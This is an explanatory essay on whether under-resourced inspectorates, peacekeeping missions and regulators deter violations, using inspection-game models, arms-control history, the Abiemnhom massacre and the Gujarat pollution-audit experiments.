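# Do under-resourced monitoring and enforcement bodies deter? Evidence from peacekeeping, arms control and AI oversight

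## How monitoring bodies deter, and what they can be short of

Inspectorates, peacekeeping missions and regulators are meant to ensure that states, armed groups and companies follow agreed rules. The governments that create them often provide less money, staff, access or authority than the task needs. The United Nations had stationed roughly three dozen peacekeepers in Abiemnhom, a remote town in South Sudan, when between 1,000 and 1,500 armed men attacked it on 1 March 2026 and at least 213 people died, according to ABC News' *UN peacekeepers failed to protect civilians before South Sudan massacre, Amnesty says* (2026).

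Deterrence means leading someone to keep a rule because they expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. It is credible only if the would-be violator believes that others can notice the violation and will then act. Two kinds of organisation influence this belief. A monitoring body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), observes and reports whether others keep the rules. An enforcement body, such as an armed peacekeeping mission or an export-control agency, can itself stop or punish a violation. Both depend on backers, the states or authorities that fund them and decide whether their findings have consequences. In arms control, deterrence is the declared aim. The preface to Sur's *Disarmament and Arms Limitation Obligations* (1994), a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, states that verification also builds confidence but that its main purpose is to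 deter cheating.

### The deterrence condition

A state or firm thinking of breaking a rule stands to gain an amount g if it escapes punishment. If it is punished, it forfeits that gain and loses a further amount L. Punishment happens only if an inspector looks (probability p), the inspection finds the violation (probability b), and somebody acts on the finding (probability r). Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of punishment is p × b × r. The detection probability is p × b, and the response probability is r.

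The violator's expected return is (1 − pbr) × g − pbr × L. Setting this at zero or below and rearranging gives the condition under which violation does not pay:

p × b × r ≥ g / (g + L)

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. Suppose the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, so that the threshold is 0.10. An inspectorate visits half of all sites (p = 0.5) and detects nine in ten violations at those sites (b = 0.9), but its backers punish only one finding in five (r = 0.2). The combined chance of punishment is 0.09, slightly too low to deter. If the backers punish two findings in five, the chance rises to 0.18 and a violator can expect to lose on average, with no change in the inspectors' work.

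Because the terms are multiplied, if r is 0.05, an inspectorate that visits every site every time with perfect instruments still reaches only 0.05. That is half of what it needs, and no increase in its own budget can close the gap.

Heavier penalties can compensate for thin inspection, up to a point. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) state that when punishment is certain, it must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it, but need not match the harm to the victim. By the same reasoning, if only one violation in ten is punished, the penalty must be ten times the gain, which is what the threshold of 0.10 means. Few backers want to impose penalties that large, and a penalty nobody expects them to impose lowers r.

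The condition is a simplification. It treats the inspector's behavior as fixed, whereas in models called inspection games each side considers what the other is likely to do. It also assumes that violators break the rules knowingly and after weighing the consequences, which one of the schools discussed below disputes.

### Five shortages

A monitoring body can be short of several different things, and these shortages affect different terms of the product, though people tend to describe weak bodies as underfunded.

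Money is the most visible resource a monitoring body can lack, and the least specific, because a shortage of money leads to shortages of other things. In April 2026 the Security Council renewed the mandate of the UN mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) and lowered its authorised ceiling from 17,000 troops to 12,000, ABC News reported. Fewer troops mean fewer patrols, so p falls first. If a body instead cuts spending on laboratories or satellite images, b falls.

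A body may also have few staff by design. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit with five core staff members, according to Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova (2025), in *Compliance and Enforcement*. They give administrative help to the member states, and the treaty has no inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons, so routine p is close to zero. Staffing that looks adequate in quiet times can also fail through enforcement swamping, when so many break the rule at once that each violator's risk drops.

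Even inspectors with full budgets need access. Peacekeepers and inspectors usually work with host-state consent, the agreement of the government on whose territory they operate, and a government can stop cooperating without formally withdrawing consent. In 2024 a fuel blockade threatened the work of UNMISS, and its head had to urge the government to let the mission operate without impediment, according to Eye Radio's *UNMISS bolsters peacekeeping bases amid fresh violence* (2024). Geography can also restrict access. UNMISS's *Mongolian peacekeepers overcome dire conditions to protect civilians in conflict-prone Abiemnhom* describes a base that floods had cut off from the roads, supplied by a single helicopter that came on Wednesdays. Partial access lowers b more than p. In the early years of the SALT I agreement on strategic arms, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during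 modification work, so satellites still passed overhead but could not observe the work underneath. The agreement barred deliberate concealment from the other side's monitoring, and Chayes and Chayes's *On Compliance* (1993) treats the shelters as an example of how both superpowers tested its limits.

Inspectors' legal authority limits what they may look for and what they may conclude. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Ifft points out in *Witness for the Prosecution* that even clear evidence of preparations would therefore not be grounds for requesting an inspection. He also distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is the political judgement on whether a party complies. Under the bilateral treaties he describes, inspection teams may report an "ambiguity"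 but not a "violation". This restriction makes fieldwork less confrontational, and inspectors on site may lack the information needed for a sound judgement. But it also adds a step between finding and response, which could delay the response.

Backing affects r almost exclusively. In 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but neither had acted by the time Ifft wrote about it. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto enforcement. Sur asks what use increasingly intrusive verification would be if its conclusions led to no action, much as Fred Iklé had asked in 1961 what comes after detection. An inspectorate can't fix a lack of backing with more money, because it needs other people to be willing to act.

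Poor coordination can produce the same effects even when every body involved has enough money. Detection suffers when national intelligence services withhold what they know to protect their sources, because the agency with the right to inspect may not learn where to look. Ifft thinks full sharing can't and shouldn't happen, but suggests that states could at least direct inspectors to suspicious sites without explaining how they came to suspect them. Each additional body that has to agree on a response also makes inaction more likely. Suppose a finding must pass from an inspectorate to a governing board, then to the Security Council, and then to states willing to apply sanctions, and that each of the last three acts on half of what reaches it. Then r is 0.125, and with the p and b of the worked example the product is under 0.06.

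### Belief and its lags

A violator acts on its beliefs about p, b and r. It can only infer their values, mostly from what happened to others or from what it got away with itself.

The clearest Cold War illustration concerns radars that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union placed some of its Pechora-type radars as far as 400 kilometres inside the border. Whether this breached the treaty was debatable, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought American silence over the first sites contributed to the choice of the second. They make plain that this is speculation about Soviet motives, but it fits the expected mechanism, in which the Soviet government tested the American response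 at little risk and revised its estimate of r.

Similarly, impunity for an earlier attack may have contributed to the massacre at Abiemnhom, according to Amnesty International's *Authorities, UN Must Investigate Failure to Protect Victims of Abiemnom Massacre* (2026). Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues note that a single violation need not weaken a norm, and can even reaffirm it if others condemn the act or the violator feels obliged to make excuses, but that repeated violations without a reaction may erode it over time.

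States can also expect stronger enforcement than a treaty formally provides. Dai credits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom with showing that some US-Soviet arms agreements held partly because each side expected punishment for any dramatic breach, although the treaties had no formal enforcement provisions.

So a body's reputation can keep deterring violations for a while after the true product has fallen. If the product has dropped to 0.09 but potential violators still think it is 0.18, they hold back until one of them tries and the others see what happens. A body that has just recovered its funding may also face violations from people who have not noticed that violating is no longer worthwhile.

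### Three positions on what holds violators back

States comply with most treaties, though most carry little threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues, who take the enforcement position, argue that this doesn't show punishment is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign ones that ask for little they wouldn't have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it demands and what a state would otherwise do. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs from 100 per cent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation as the cuts deepen. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

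Their best case is oil pollution from tankers. Between 1954 and 1978 an international regime set limits on discharges at sea, and ships exceeded them many times over. The regime then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. A missing tank is easier to see than a discharge at night, so violations were more likely to be detected. But port states could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. Advocates of the rival school had used the same case to show the value of transparency. It supports both schools, because detection became easier and penalties rose at the same time.

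Downs and colleagues concede that they have no settled explanation for the deep arms cuts made without enforcement clauses around the end of the Cold War. They suggest only that the collapse of the Soviet system had made those cuts less deep than they looked. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and domestic politics have promoted cooperation more than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

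The management position holds that most violations are not calculated. Chayes and Chayes argue that states have a general propensity to comply. Recalculating the value of every commitment takes a lot of effort, so officials follow established rules by default. States also help to shape treaties around their own interests, and their officials feel bound by law. What looks like cheating usually happens because the text is ambiguous, the change takes time, or the state lacks the capacity to comply. For example, a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent must then make power companies and drivers do it. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and note that governments seldom use them. They prefer clearer rules, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. They acknowledge that they assume a propensity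 to comply because the assumption is useful, and that neither it nor the opposing view can be proved statistically in its general form.

Some violations are deliberate, and on these the enforcement side has the stronger examples. Under the naval limits agreed between the world wars, Japan's battleship Yamato was 95 per cent heavier than announced, and ambiguity cannot explain the difference.

Chayes and Chayes, of the management school, argue in a passage quoted by Downs and colleagues that a high probability of discovery deters deliberate cheats with or without sanctions, because discovery removes the benefit. But if a discovered violator loses only its gain, L in the deterrence condition is zero and the threshold is 1, so only certain discovery deters. A lower probability is enough when cheating is itself expensive. If a secret programme costs 0.3 to attempt and brings 1 if it stays secret,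 a detection probability of 0.7 deters it. Openness can therefore deter a costly secret weapons programme much better than it can deter a raid.

Peacekeeping practitioners act on a third idea, that a visible presence deters even attackers it is too weak to stop. Thirty soldiers can't stop a thousand attackers, but killing or openly defying them turns a local fight into a dispute with the United Nations and the government that sent the troops. A leader who wants aid, recognition or a place in negotiations could lose them as a result. In the terms of the condition, presence raises L and r for any act that involves the peacekeepers, whatever their firepower. UNMISS set up the Abiemnhom base in August 2024 to help deter cattle raids and revenge attacks, and had 80 soldiers there at the time of the April 2025 attack, according to Zawya's *United Nations Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) peacekeepers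 from Mongolia protect hundreds*. According to UNMISS, their commander valued patrols more for the contact and trust they create than for checking security.

The weak point in this argument is that attacking peacekeepers does the attacker more political damage than attacking the people around them, so raiders who leave the base alone may suffer little. Not everyone has diplomatic standing to protect either, so the argument looks more persuasive for a government or an organised rebel movement than for armed youths settling a feud.

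### What each position predicts when a budget is cut

On the enforcement position, a cut matters when it pushes the product below the threshold. If the inspectorate that reached 0.18 loses a third of its inspections, the product falls to 0.12 and a well-informed violator is still deterred. If it loses half, the product falls to 0.09 and violation becomes worthwhile. The damage is likely to appear first where the gain from cheating is largest, and a modest cut elsewhere may do no visible harm.

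According to the management position, the effect of a budget cut depends on what is cut. Having fewer inspectors should matter little if most states mean to comply. Cutting training, legal advice or technical assistance should lead to more late reports and missed targets, mostly in the states with the weakest administrations, even though states would be no less willing to comply.

If a monitoring body deters by being present, it can lose many of its staff before deterrence weakens, provided that its post stays open and its patrols go out, but closing the post is dangerous. UNMISS seems to have reasoned this way after the massacre. It put off closing the Abiemnhom base despite financial pressure because residents feared that they would be vulnerable without it, according to Africanews' *Threatened by floods, South Sudan Unity state hopes for help from UN* (2026).

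These predictions are hard to test with violation counts because governments that expect weak enforcement can write undemanding rules. The compliance rate will then look healthy unless someone examines what the rules require. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras in her district now play easier pieces.

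## Mathematical models of thin enforcement

The deterrence condition treats the chance of inspection as fixed. In an inspection game, the inspector chooses how often to inspect, and its choice depends on how often it expects to find a violation. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious attempts at such models to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections. Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to tax audits, fare dodging and pollution.

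### The inspection game

Suppose an inspector and a state each decide what to do this month without seeing the other's choice. An inspection costs the inspector c and always exposes any violation. Exposure averts harm D, which is larger than c. The state gains g from an unnoticed violation and loses L from an exposed one. If it complies, its payoff is zero. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell below.

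| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −c, 0 | −c, −L |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −D, g |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies. Inspecting a compliant state wastes c, so the inspector stops. The state then violates, which makes inspection worthwhile again. Both sides therefore randomize in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The inspector inspects with probability p and the state violates with probability q. Each probability leaves the other side indifferent between its two options.

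Violating brings the state (1 − p) × g − p × L on average, and complying brings it nothing. The two are equal when p = g / (g + L), which is the deterrence threshold again. An inspection costs the inspector c whatever the state does, while not inspecting costs it q × D on average. These are equal when

q = c / D

The penalty L does not appear in this formula. With c = 2, D = 10, g = 1 and L = 9, the inspector inspects 10 per cent of the time and the state violates 20 per cent. If the penalty rises to 19, the inspection rate falls to 5 per cent and the violation rate stays at 20 per cent. At the old inspection rate, the heavier penalty would make the state comply, but the inspector would then have less reason to inspect and would cut back until violation was tempting again. Cheaper inspections do reduce violations, since halving c halves q.

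The result depends on what the inspector gains from inspecting. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on public transport in Munich, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine reduces dodging there only because the transport authority keeps the money and so gains more from checking, whereas an arms inspectorate earns nothing from a sanction. The actual frequency of checks in Munich came close to the predicted value, which is the fare divided by the fine. The model also predicted that fines would just cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

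Weak detection and weak backing also raise the violation rate if an inspection averts harm only when it finds the violation (probability b) and somebody acts on the finding (probability r). The inspector's gain from inspecting a violator then falls to b × r × D, and the violation rate q becomes c / (b × r × D). If b is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the violation rate in the example rises from 20 to 44 per cent. If r drops to 0.2, an inspection costs more than the harm it averts on average, so an inspector that weighs the two stops inspecting.

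The inspector in this game can inspect as often as it likes. Suppose instead that its budget covers inspections in only 8 per cent of months, below the 10 per cent threshold. The inspected party then gains by violating every month, so the violation rate rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent.

False alarms can prevent steady compliance even when inspections cost nothing. In Avenhaus's model of a treaty inspectorate that ignores its inspection costs, steady compliance is an equilibrium as long as the detection probability exceeds the threshold. When he adds false alarms that harm both sides, it is no longer an equilibrium, because an inspector facing a state that always complies can only lose by inspecting. As before, the violation rate depends on the inspector's losses and the accuracy of its tests, but not on the penalty. Suppose the inspector values exposing a violation ten times as much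 as avoiding a false alarm, inspections detect nine violations in ten, and one inspection in twenty of a compliant state raises a false alarm. The state then violates about one time in 180.

### Public commitment to an inspection rate

In the basic game, the state violates some of the time because it knows that the inspector would rather not inspect. An inspector that can publicly commit to a rate just above the threshold does better, because the state can no longer expect it to relax. Without commitment, the inspector in the example loses 2 on average, 0.2 from inspections and 1.8 from missed violations. If it commits to a rate slightly above 10 per cent, it loses only about 0.2, all from inspections.

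Game theorists use the term "inspector leadership" for an inspector's commitment to an inspection rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on earlier work by Maschler and shows that an inspector raises its payoff by committing to the same rate it would have used anyway, so it hardly needs to inspect more often. Compliance improves because the state believes the rate will hold.

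That belief is hard to sustain. If the commitment works, every inspection finds a compliant state, and anyone who reviews the accounts sees only spending on inspections that found no violations. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) also points out that policy makers usually delegate enforcement to agencies with their own aims, and that potential offenders may not believe what the authorities announce.

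An inspectorate with an insecure budget can't guarantee by itself that it will carry out the inspections it announces. Suppose it announces an inspection rate of 12 per cent, when 10 per cent is enough to deter, but its backers may halve its funds, and so its rate, before the inspections take place. If the state puts the chance of a cut at one in four, it expects an average rate of 10.5 per cent and complies. If it puts the chance at one in two, it expects 9 per cent and violates, even if the cut never comes. A state that can wait for the budget vote does better still, because it can choose to violate only if the cut happens. On this reasoning, money guaranteed for several years deters more than the same amount voted annually.

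The state may also be able to count the inspector's visits. Von Stengel analyses a version of a game first studied by Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the state sees each inspection. After the last one, the state can violate without risk. Suppose a state wants to commit one violation within twelve months and the penalty equals the gain, so the threshold is 0.5. If the state could not observe inspections, even afterwards, six in randomly chosen months would be just enough to reduce its expected profit to zero. If it can count them, its expected profit under von Stengel's formula is 18 per cent of the gain. With only one inspection in the year, it is 85 per cent.

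The inspector's best response is to hold inspections in reserve. If it has only one for the year, it should use that inspection in the first month with a probability of only 1 in 13. If it publicly commits to such a random schedule, the state complies as long as any inspections remain. An inspectorate whose travel budget visibly runs out in October would stop deterring violations then, however good its earlier inspections were.

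### Dividing a fixed effort

Most inspectorates watch several states at once. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, motivated by the IAEA, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) ask how an inspector should divide a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time between two states, and how much the inspector needs to deter both. In their model, inspections can miss violations, and the best division depends on how the chance of detection rises with effort.

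Suppose the inspector has two teams to cover two states, and each state complies if it faces a detection probability of at least 0.25. If one team detects a violation with probability 0.3 and a second team raises this to 0.4, the inspector should send one team to each state. Both states then face a probability of 0.3 and comply. If the inspector instead sent both teams to one state chosen at random, each state would face a probability of 0.2 and neither would comply.

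Some violations are hard to find without a large effort. Suppose one team would detect a violation with probability 0.1, but two together would do so with probability 0.6. If the inspector sends one team to each of two states, each state faces a 0.1 chance of detection, and both violate. If it draws lots and sends both teams to the same state, each state's chance of detection before the draw is 0.3, and both comply. Avenhaus and Kilgour show that, in general, an inspector should spread its effort when returns diminish (a concave detection function) and concentrate it on a randomly chosen state when returns increase (a convex one).

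They add that constraints set in advance can make inspection significantly less efficient. A rule that every state receives the same number of visits would be such a constraint. It is politically attractive for an international body, but it would remove deterrence in the example with increasing returns.

When detection rises in proportion to effort, the minimum effort that deters every violation is the sum of the minimums for each site. Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013) derive this for one violator with several sites in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*. Suppose a violation is worth 1 to the violator at the first site and 0.5 at the second, the penalty for exposure is 1 at either, and a team that spends all its time at a site detects every violation there. Deterrence then takes 0.50 of a team's time at the first site and 0.33 at the second, so the inspector needs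 0.83 of a team. With anything less, violation still pays at one or more sites, and in equilibrium the violator is certain to violate somewhere. Extra funding that still falls short of the full amount reduces the violator's gain but does not stop the violation.

More money can leave the inspector worse off. With slightly under 0.25 of a team, the inspector puts all its effort into the first site, the violator uses only that site, and the inspector catches the violator about a quarter of the time. With slightly over 0.25, the first site is no longer more attractive to the violator than the unguarded second one. The violator then divides its violations evenly between the two, and the inspector's success rate drops to about an eighth before further funding raises it again. This calculation ignores any difference in the harm violations do at the two sites, and an inspector may be content to see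 violations move somewhere less damaging.

The deterrence threshold implies that the lower the penalty, the closer an inspector must come to inspecting everything. Deutsch and colleagues cite a model by Haphuriwat and others with a similar result, in which the inspector will probably have to inspect everything unless it can retaliate severely.

### Enforcement swamping and dynamic concentration

When an enforcer can punish only a limited number of violators at a time, each violation lowers the other violators' risk of punishment. The models so far leave this out, because in them a state's risk depends on the inspector's effort and not on how many others break the rule. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report for the US Department of Justice, calls this effect swamping and compares offenders with prey animals in a herd. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*,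 formally modeled it and found two equilibria, one with many violations and one with few. Each sustains itself, and the same people facing the same enforcer can end up in either.

Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* gives an example in which Al and Bob must each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If only one violates, he is sure to pay $15, so he would rather comply. If both violate, each has an even chance of being punished and pays $7.50 on average, which is less than the $10 for complying. Al moves first and can predict that Bob will follow him, so both violate, and the enforcer punishes one of them every round. If the enforcer could punish both, both would comply and it would never have to punish anyone.

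Suppose an enforcer can punish 20 violators a month, and each of 100 actors complies if its risk of punishment is at least 0.4. If all 100 violate, the risk is 20/100, or 0.2, and they continue. If the number of violators falls to 50 or fewer, the risk is at least 20/50, or 0.4, and the remaining violators start to comply too. The enforcer could also achieve this by temporarily doubling its capacity to 40, which would raise the risk to 40/100, or 0.4, even with all 100 violating. Once everyone complies, it can return to 20.

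A budget cut made when everyone is complying may have no visible effect at first, and backers may conclude that it was harmless. If capacity falls from 20 punishments to 10, a lone violator still faces certain punishment, so nobody has a reason to violate as long as everyone else complies. But the number of simultaneous violators the system can deter has fallen from 50 to 25. If a crisis leads 30 actors to violate together, the old capacity would have given each a 0.67 risk of punishment, and they would have stopped. The reduced capacity gives each a risk of 0.33, so they continue, and others gain by joining them.

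An enforcer facing 100 violators with no prospect of more funding can still bring them into compliance through dynamic concentration. It announces that for now it will punish only violators on a list of 40. Their risk of punishment is 20/40, or 0.5, so they comply. It then does the same with the next 40, who also face a risk of 0.5, and warns the first group that anyone who relapses will be punished first. The last 20 face a risk of 20/20, so they are certain to be punished if they violate. The enforcer could stop using lists once 50 actors comply, because evenly spread enforcement would then deter the rest.

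In the example of Al and Bob, the enforcer only has to announce that it will punish Al if both violate. Al then complies, and because Bob would now be certain to be punished for violating, he complies too. According to the abstract reprinted by Computational Legal Studies, concentrated sanctions can tip a system into compliance with less punishment than random enforcement needs, especially after warnings. Kleiman cites Hawaii's HOPE probation programme as evidence that enforcers can apply the principle in practice.

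The main drawback is that the other 60 actors can break the rules without punishment while the enforcer works on the first 40. That may be tolerable for parking offences, but it is much harder to accept for massacres or weapons programmes.

A sudden jump in violations isn't enough to show that swamping has occurred, because violations might also spread by contagion. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* models crime much like an infection and also finds a tipping point between low-crime and high-crime equilibria. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an observer would need to know whether the risk per violation fell before the violations spread.

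### Why a punishment deters for a while

Enforcers often work in bursts. After a crackdown or a prominent fine, offending tends to fall for a time and then return. Dilmé and Garrett list several examples of this residual deterrence, including paper mills that reduced their water pollution after the US Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby. The plain inspection game can't explain this pattern, because if a regulator can start and stop inspecting at no cost, a conviction last month gives firms no reason to think the regulator is inspecting now.

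The model therefore adds a cost, S, which the regulator pays whenever it resumes inspections after a pause. It may have to hire specialists, equip a laboratory or learn how an industry works. Firms can see convictions but not inspections. When they see a conviction, they learn that the regulator was active and expect that it probably still is, because stopping would mean paying S again to restart. Fewer firms then offend. As time passes without another conviction, firms think it increasingly likely that the regulator has stopped, and offending climbs back to its usual level.

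The start-up cost also raises that usual level. Outside the quiet periods, the share of firms that offend is

(1 − δ)(i + S) / (y − δS)

where y is the regulator's reward for a conviction, (1 − δ)i is the cost of inspecting for one period, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures the weight the regulator gives to the next period. With y = 1, i = 1 and δ = 0.9, the share is 10 per cent if restarting is free and 27 per cent if restarting costs half the reward. A higher S makes the quiet periods longer as well, so its overall effect is not obvious. Dilmé and Garrett prove that a lower S reduces average offending in the long run when δ is high enough, and say they could not settle the question for other values.

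A long lull after a punishment may therefore indicate a regulator that is slow to start rather than effective. An agency that saves money by dismissing its specialists between cases raises S. It may not notice the damage if it judges itself by how long firms comply after each conviction.

Some researchers instead explain the lull by psychology, suggesting that people may give too much weight to recent events. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study by Chen of British soldiers in the First World War, which found that executions for desertion modestly reduced desertion but found no evidence that a deserter was more likely to be executed following a recent desertion. They propose distinguishing the explanations by whether convictions rise or fall immediately after a conviction. Convictions must fall if offenders merely overestimate an unchanged risk, because fewer people offend, but may rise if enforcement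 has intensified. In a police crackdown in Georgetown, arrests rose while crime fell modestly, which fits a real increase in enforcement. Residents' belief that the risk had risen lasted for at least a month after the crackdown ended.

In the main version of the model, the regulator wants convictions, as a competition authority might if outsiders rank it by its prosecutions. Treaty inspectorates and peacekeepers have more reason to care about preventing violations. For a body with that aim, Dilmé and Garrett find similar cycles, but also an equilibrium in which it never inspects. If nobody would change their behaviour after a conviction, and convictions have no other value to the body, inspection wastes money. The model doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

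### Where the assumptions fail for states

These models mostly assume that would-be violators can work out the odds, but Tyler (2024) stresses that people act on the risk they perceive. Kleiman warns that offenders may not notice even a large change in enforcement unless someone tells them. States are probably better informed about p than most offenders, since they host the inspections and vote on the budgets. They know much less about r, because serious violations are rare enough to leave few precedents and each response depends on the politics of the moment. Publishing an inspection rate does little to reduce their uncertainty about r.

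The assumption of rational calculation fits governments better than most of the offenders Kleiman writes about, many of whom are impulsive and care too little about the future. He uses those traits to explain why swift and certain punishment tends to work better than severe punishment. A government planning a secret weapons programme has the time and staff to weigh the risks. But a leader who expects to lose power without the weapon may see g as enormous, and then no realistic L lowers the threshold to a level inspectors can reach. Unintended violations, which the management school considers the usual kind, seem to matter less for the mathematics. When Avenhaus allowed for passengers who had forgotten their monthly tickets, his results changed little.

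Inspection games also leave out what inspections reveal about a state that complies. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that more effective monitoring can undermine arms control, because the information collected affects the inspected state's security. This means p has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If a treaty is worth 1 to a state and each inspection exposes military secrets worth 20, the state will accept an inspection rate of at most 5 per cent. If the deterrence threshold is 10 per cent, no rate satisfies both conditions, even if the inspectorate has a bigger budget.

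The assumption that violators cannot make deals is more doubtful for states than for strangers facing a court. Under the rule that Al pays the penalty if both violate, the pair would lose $15 by violating and $20 by complying. Bob can therefore offer Al $7.50 to violate with him, which leaves both better off than if they complied. Among the 100 actors, 20 punishments cost as much in total as 50 acts of compliance, so any coalition of more than 50 that shares its losses gains by violating together. States can make such payments through alliances, trade and aid, and a permanent member of the Security Council can protect a friend with its veto. Dynamic concentration looks more promising against scattered firms or small armed groups that do not trust one another.

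The swamping model needs some adjustment for arms control, where few states violate a treaty at the same time. The scarce resource there is probably the backers' attention and willingness to confront a violator. If they can manage only one serious confrontation at once, two simultaneous violators halve each other's risk, as with Al and Bob.

Finally, the models assume that punishment ends the matter. Von Stengel's game stops when the inspector catches a violation, because a known violator is assumed to face much tighter surveillance. Of the assumptions considered here, this one fails most seriously for states, which can respond by expelling the inspectors, leaving the treaty or retaliating against whoever punished them. If tolerating a violation would harm the backers by 10 units and retaliation for punishing it would harm them by 12, they will tolerate it. A state that can work this out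 will treat r as zero, however often the inspectors come. Backers may also be tempted to start a campaign of concentrated enforcement with the states least able to retaliate, but a stronger state would learn little about its own risk from the weaker states' compliance.

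## Experiments with inspectors, auditors and police

To test the models' predictions about how violators respond when the risk of punishment changes, researchers have worked with regulators, tax offices and courts that agreed to vary their enforcement at random. Because chance decides who faces stricter enforcement, later differences between the groups are hard to attribute to anything else.

### More inspections for a stretched regulator

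The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants in a heavily industrial Indian state. It took part in two trials at around the same time, one of inspections and one of private auditors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the inspection trial, in which the board doubled its rate of inspection for a treatment group of plants and had to assign the additional visits at random. These plants increased their compliance only slightly.

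Which plants are visited seems to matter more than the average p across all plants. When the board chose its own visits, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that this poor targeting explains the weak result.

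Extreme violators matter because the board kept its heaviest penalties for them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports the auditor trial, found that the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its own inspection gave a reading of up to one and a half times the legal limit, but in over 70 per cent when the reading was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an extra visit, and little pollution to cut.

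The 2018 study fitted a model of the board's behaviour to the trial results to separate the effect of additional visits from the effect of choosing plants at random. In its simulations, a given number of inspections reduces pollution three times as much when the board chooses the plants as when they are chosen at random. This ratio depends on the model, since the trial never gave the board extra inspections to use as it liked.

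Still, the Gujarat study suggests that an under-resourced enforcer is much less effective when its rules require it to treat everyone equally or at random. The game-theory models in which random visits work best mostly assume that the inspector can't tell in advance who is cheating. The Gujarat board could tell to some extent, though its information was poor, and the study finds that better monitoring would lower emissions. A polluting plant that looked clean could expect to go a year without a visit. It would probably make sense to keep a few random inspections to find such plants, even if most visits go to plants the board already suspects.

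### Auditors who no longer answer to the plant

The board's information was poor partly because it came from auditors whom the polluters chose and paid. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

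The auditor trial covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions over two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

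Auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants that stayed under the old system met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59 per cent were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, a range that looked plausible and kept the plants out of trouble.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The published figures imply that, across all pollutants, auditors under the old system exposed roughly a third of the readings that broke a limit, while those under the new system exposed about six in seven. The number of audits hardly changed, so p stayed the same while b more than doubled. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the central pool paid them, so it is unlikely that the trial merely attracted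 more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the highest fifth of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits the board's penalties, because a plant slightly over the limit could expect a mild response even when its auditor reported accurately.

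The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Several control plants had very high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine, such as the plants' long records of violations.

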